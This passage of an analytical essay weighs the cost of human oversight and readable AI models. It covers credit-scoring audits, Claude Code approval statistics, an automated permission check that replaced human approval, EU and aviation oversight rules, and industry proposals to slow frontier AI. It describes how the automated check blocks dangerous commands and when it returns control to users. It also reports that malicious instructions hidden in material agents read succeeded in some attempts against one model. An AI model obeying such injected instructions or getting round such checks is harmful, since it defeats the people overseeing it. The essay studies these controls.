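In the audit, the regulator picks a few variables, such as the applicant's average credit limit, and fits a weighted sum of them to the lender's scores. It then requires the weights to match those it would get from its own preferred score. The lender can still use any pattern that the weighted sum doesn't capture.

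Let f be the lender's preferred score and f* the regulator's. The audit is better for the regulator when

min E[(f − f* − a)²] < min E[(f* − m)²]

where a and m are weighted sums of a few variables, chosen to make each side as small as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side is what the regulator loses by using a simple score.

Suppose the best simple score leaves 40 units of error. If the lender and regulator disagree by 20 units and an audit catches 15, the remaining loss is 5, so the audit is far better. If they disagree by 100 and the audit catches 50, the remaining loss is 50, which is more than 40, so the regulator should require the simple score. Simple models are therefore worth the lost accuracy when the disagreement is large or hard to detect.

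The disagreement disappears when a hospital and its software supplier both want accurate predictions but care about different groups of patients, because an unrestricted model can be accurate for both groups. A simple model has to compromise between them.

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. To predict who would repay, the opaque model used boosted trees and 518 variables, while the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others. In the table, the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The last column shows how much more often it approves non-minority applicants.

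| What the lender uses | Mean squared error | Increase in error | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model, no audit | 0.0934 | – | 4.5 points |
| Simple model that suits the lender | 0.1103 | 18% | 1.8 points |
| Simple model that suits the regulator | 0.1142 | 22% | 1.0 point |
| Opaque model, general audit | 0.1025 | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Opaque model, targeted audit | 0.1031 | 10% | 0.0 points |

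The general audit examined the five variables that best predict repayment, much as ordinary explanation tools do. The targeted audit examined the five that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority. The targeted audit removed the approval gap with almost no further loss of accuracy. Both audited models were more accurate than either simple model.

In another test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession. In normal economic conditions, the lender's simple model approved 63% of the people who went on to default, compared with 53% for its opaque model, and also approved slightly fewer of those who repaid. The targeted audit was better for both the lender and the regulator than the regulator's preferred simple model. However, the lender would do better with a simple model it chose itself than under the audit. When errors are weighted as the lender weights them, 80% for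 normal times and 20% for a recession, its simple model has an error of 0.123 and the audited model has an error of 0.131.

The advantage was measured against a straight-line formula with five variables, which is a poor stand-in for the best readable models. An explainable boosting machine would probably have closed much of the gap. The audit also requires the regulator to know what it disagrees with the lender about, so it would miss a problem like the asthma pattern, which nobody was looking for. And an audit of average weights doesn't show a rejected applicant what counted against them, so it can't replace the duty to give reasons.

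### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents provide the largest body of data on people giving up decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

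Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who interrupt more may be attempting harder work. Those who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so the figures don't show how any one person changed.

On Anthropic's service for developers, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but 67% of actions in the most complex work. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks that are hardest to check.

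Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that requiring users to approve actions provided little protection. Users accepted 97% of requests, but that alone proves nothing because most actions are harmless and a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them. An experiment provides stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

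Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six that the check allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total to 943 and the rate by about half a percentage point. The testers were not working on their own code, and might have taken more care if they had been.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Many users were already avoiding these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted the automated check because tired engineers were bypassing permissions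 altogether. This matches the earlier field reports of developers switching off policies that were too narrow.

This change replaced a person with another opaque model. Users can still write rules that forbid particular commands, and those rules apply before the action reaches the model. The model judges everything else, because nobody can list in advance every command that might destroy something valuable. Engineers could list the dangers of a cooling system in advance, because most of them are a temperature or pressure outside a known range.

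Anthropic reports that business customers using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. If the check caused the whole increase, approving actions by hand would reduce the number of changes by 20% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25). However, customers chose whether to adopt the check, and the most active teams may have adopted it first. The number of changes is also a poor measure of their value.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar automatic review mode. The available comparison covers attacks, not how often users approve actions. An outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. The attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review, and in none against Anthropic's models with the equivalent check.

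People did use their authority over larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many rejections were probably about preferences, not safety. Still, a person who reads one plan is more likely to influence the work than one who clicks through a hundred commands.

### Laws about who decides

Some rules reserve authority for people regardless of the drawbacks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that score people for credit, so that a person can oversee them. The person must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

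These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

The Act generally requires that a person be able to intervene, not that a person make each decision. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were able to intervene but did so on fewer than one dangerous command in seven. A company could therefore satisfy the wording of such a rule with a reviewer whose authority is almost entirely formal. Regulators could detect this by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

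Aviation guidance is more explicit about who decides. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, who makes the decision. At level 2 the AI works in a team with people and can make and carry out some decisions while a person oversees it. At level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. The agency has developed its requirements for the lower levels first. A manufacturer can therefore avoid some regulatory work by keeping its system advisory, which partly offsets the safety tax of leaving the decision to a pilot.

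### Sharing the cost among rivals

A rule that binds every competitor removes one part of the tax, the loss of customers or a lead when a firm is careful alone. AI companies began asking for such rules in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that developers should slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant sacrifices.

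Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. None of this requires legible components, but the wait would leave the important decision of when to let a model do AI research to people who have had time to examine the model.

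A laboratory might not wait unless its competitors did too, because delay acts like a higher price, as described earlier. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, being 60 to 90 days behind is like charging 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as competitors for the same performance.

Amodei also describes a way to spread safety practices without a law. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that recruits and customers notice and value, but is less likely to work for an expensive control deep inside a product, where outsiders can't see it.

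Anthropic has taken some steps by itself. Amodei reports that it has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees the November essay as a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland argues that a slowdown within the United States isn't enough, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the country's lead over China.

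David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News in September that fears about AI were turning into a panic. The title of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* summarises his position. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to serve themselves.

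The objection has some force. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it and one with $200 million would pay 10%. Making every developer wait equally long would also preserve the leader's advantage. Legislators could reduce the burden on small firms by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A rule that serves a company's interests can also benefit the public. In the race models, a common rule does so because it protects careful firms from losing.

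*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic, but VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. A company gives up little by calling for limits in general. Supporting a specific bill that would delay its own next model would be a better sign of commitment.

### Price, liability, regulation or convenience

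Convenience best explains why people stopped approving individual actions. Google's operators complained about the effort, and Claude Code's users were turning off approval requests before Anthropic changed the default. Price explains why Google replaced its old cooling methods but not the whole pattern, because a company that cared only about energy would not have confined the new system to a narrower range than necessary.

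Liability may explain why Google kept those limits. If the AI overheated a data centre, Google would bear most of the loss, so it had good reason to pay for protection. If this explanation is right, firms should have weaker controls where people outside the firm bear the harm. The cases here don't test this because they don't compare similar firms that faced different liability.

Regulation mattered most in lending and aviation, where it required firms to give reasons and keep humans in authority, whether or not firms found this convenient. It has not generally made firms choose readable models.

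The choice of cases limits all of these conclusions. Companies are more likely to publicize a successful change than a failed one, and a firm that keeps people in charge has nothing to announce. Suppose 100 firms consider automating a decision and half of them do it. If ten of those 50 publish an account and only one of the others does, ten of the 11 published accounts will come from firms that automated, even though only half of all the firms did. Anthropic's usage data partly avoid this problem because they cover all of a product's users, but software developers can undo most of their agents' mistakes, and people may keep making decisions themselves for longer in work where they can't undo mistakes.
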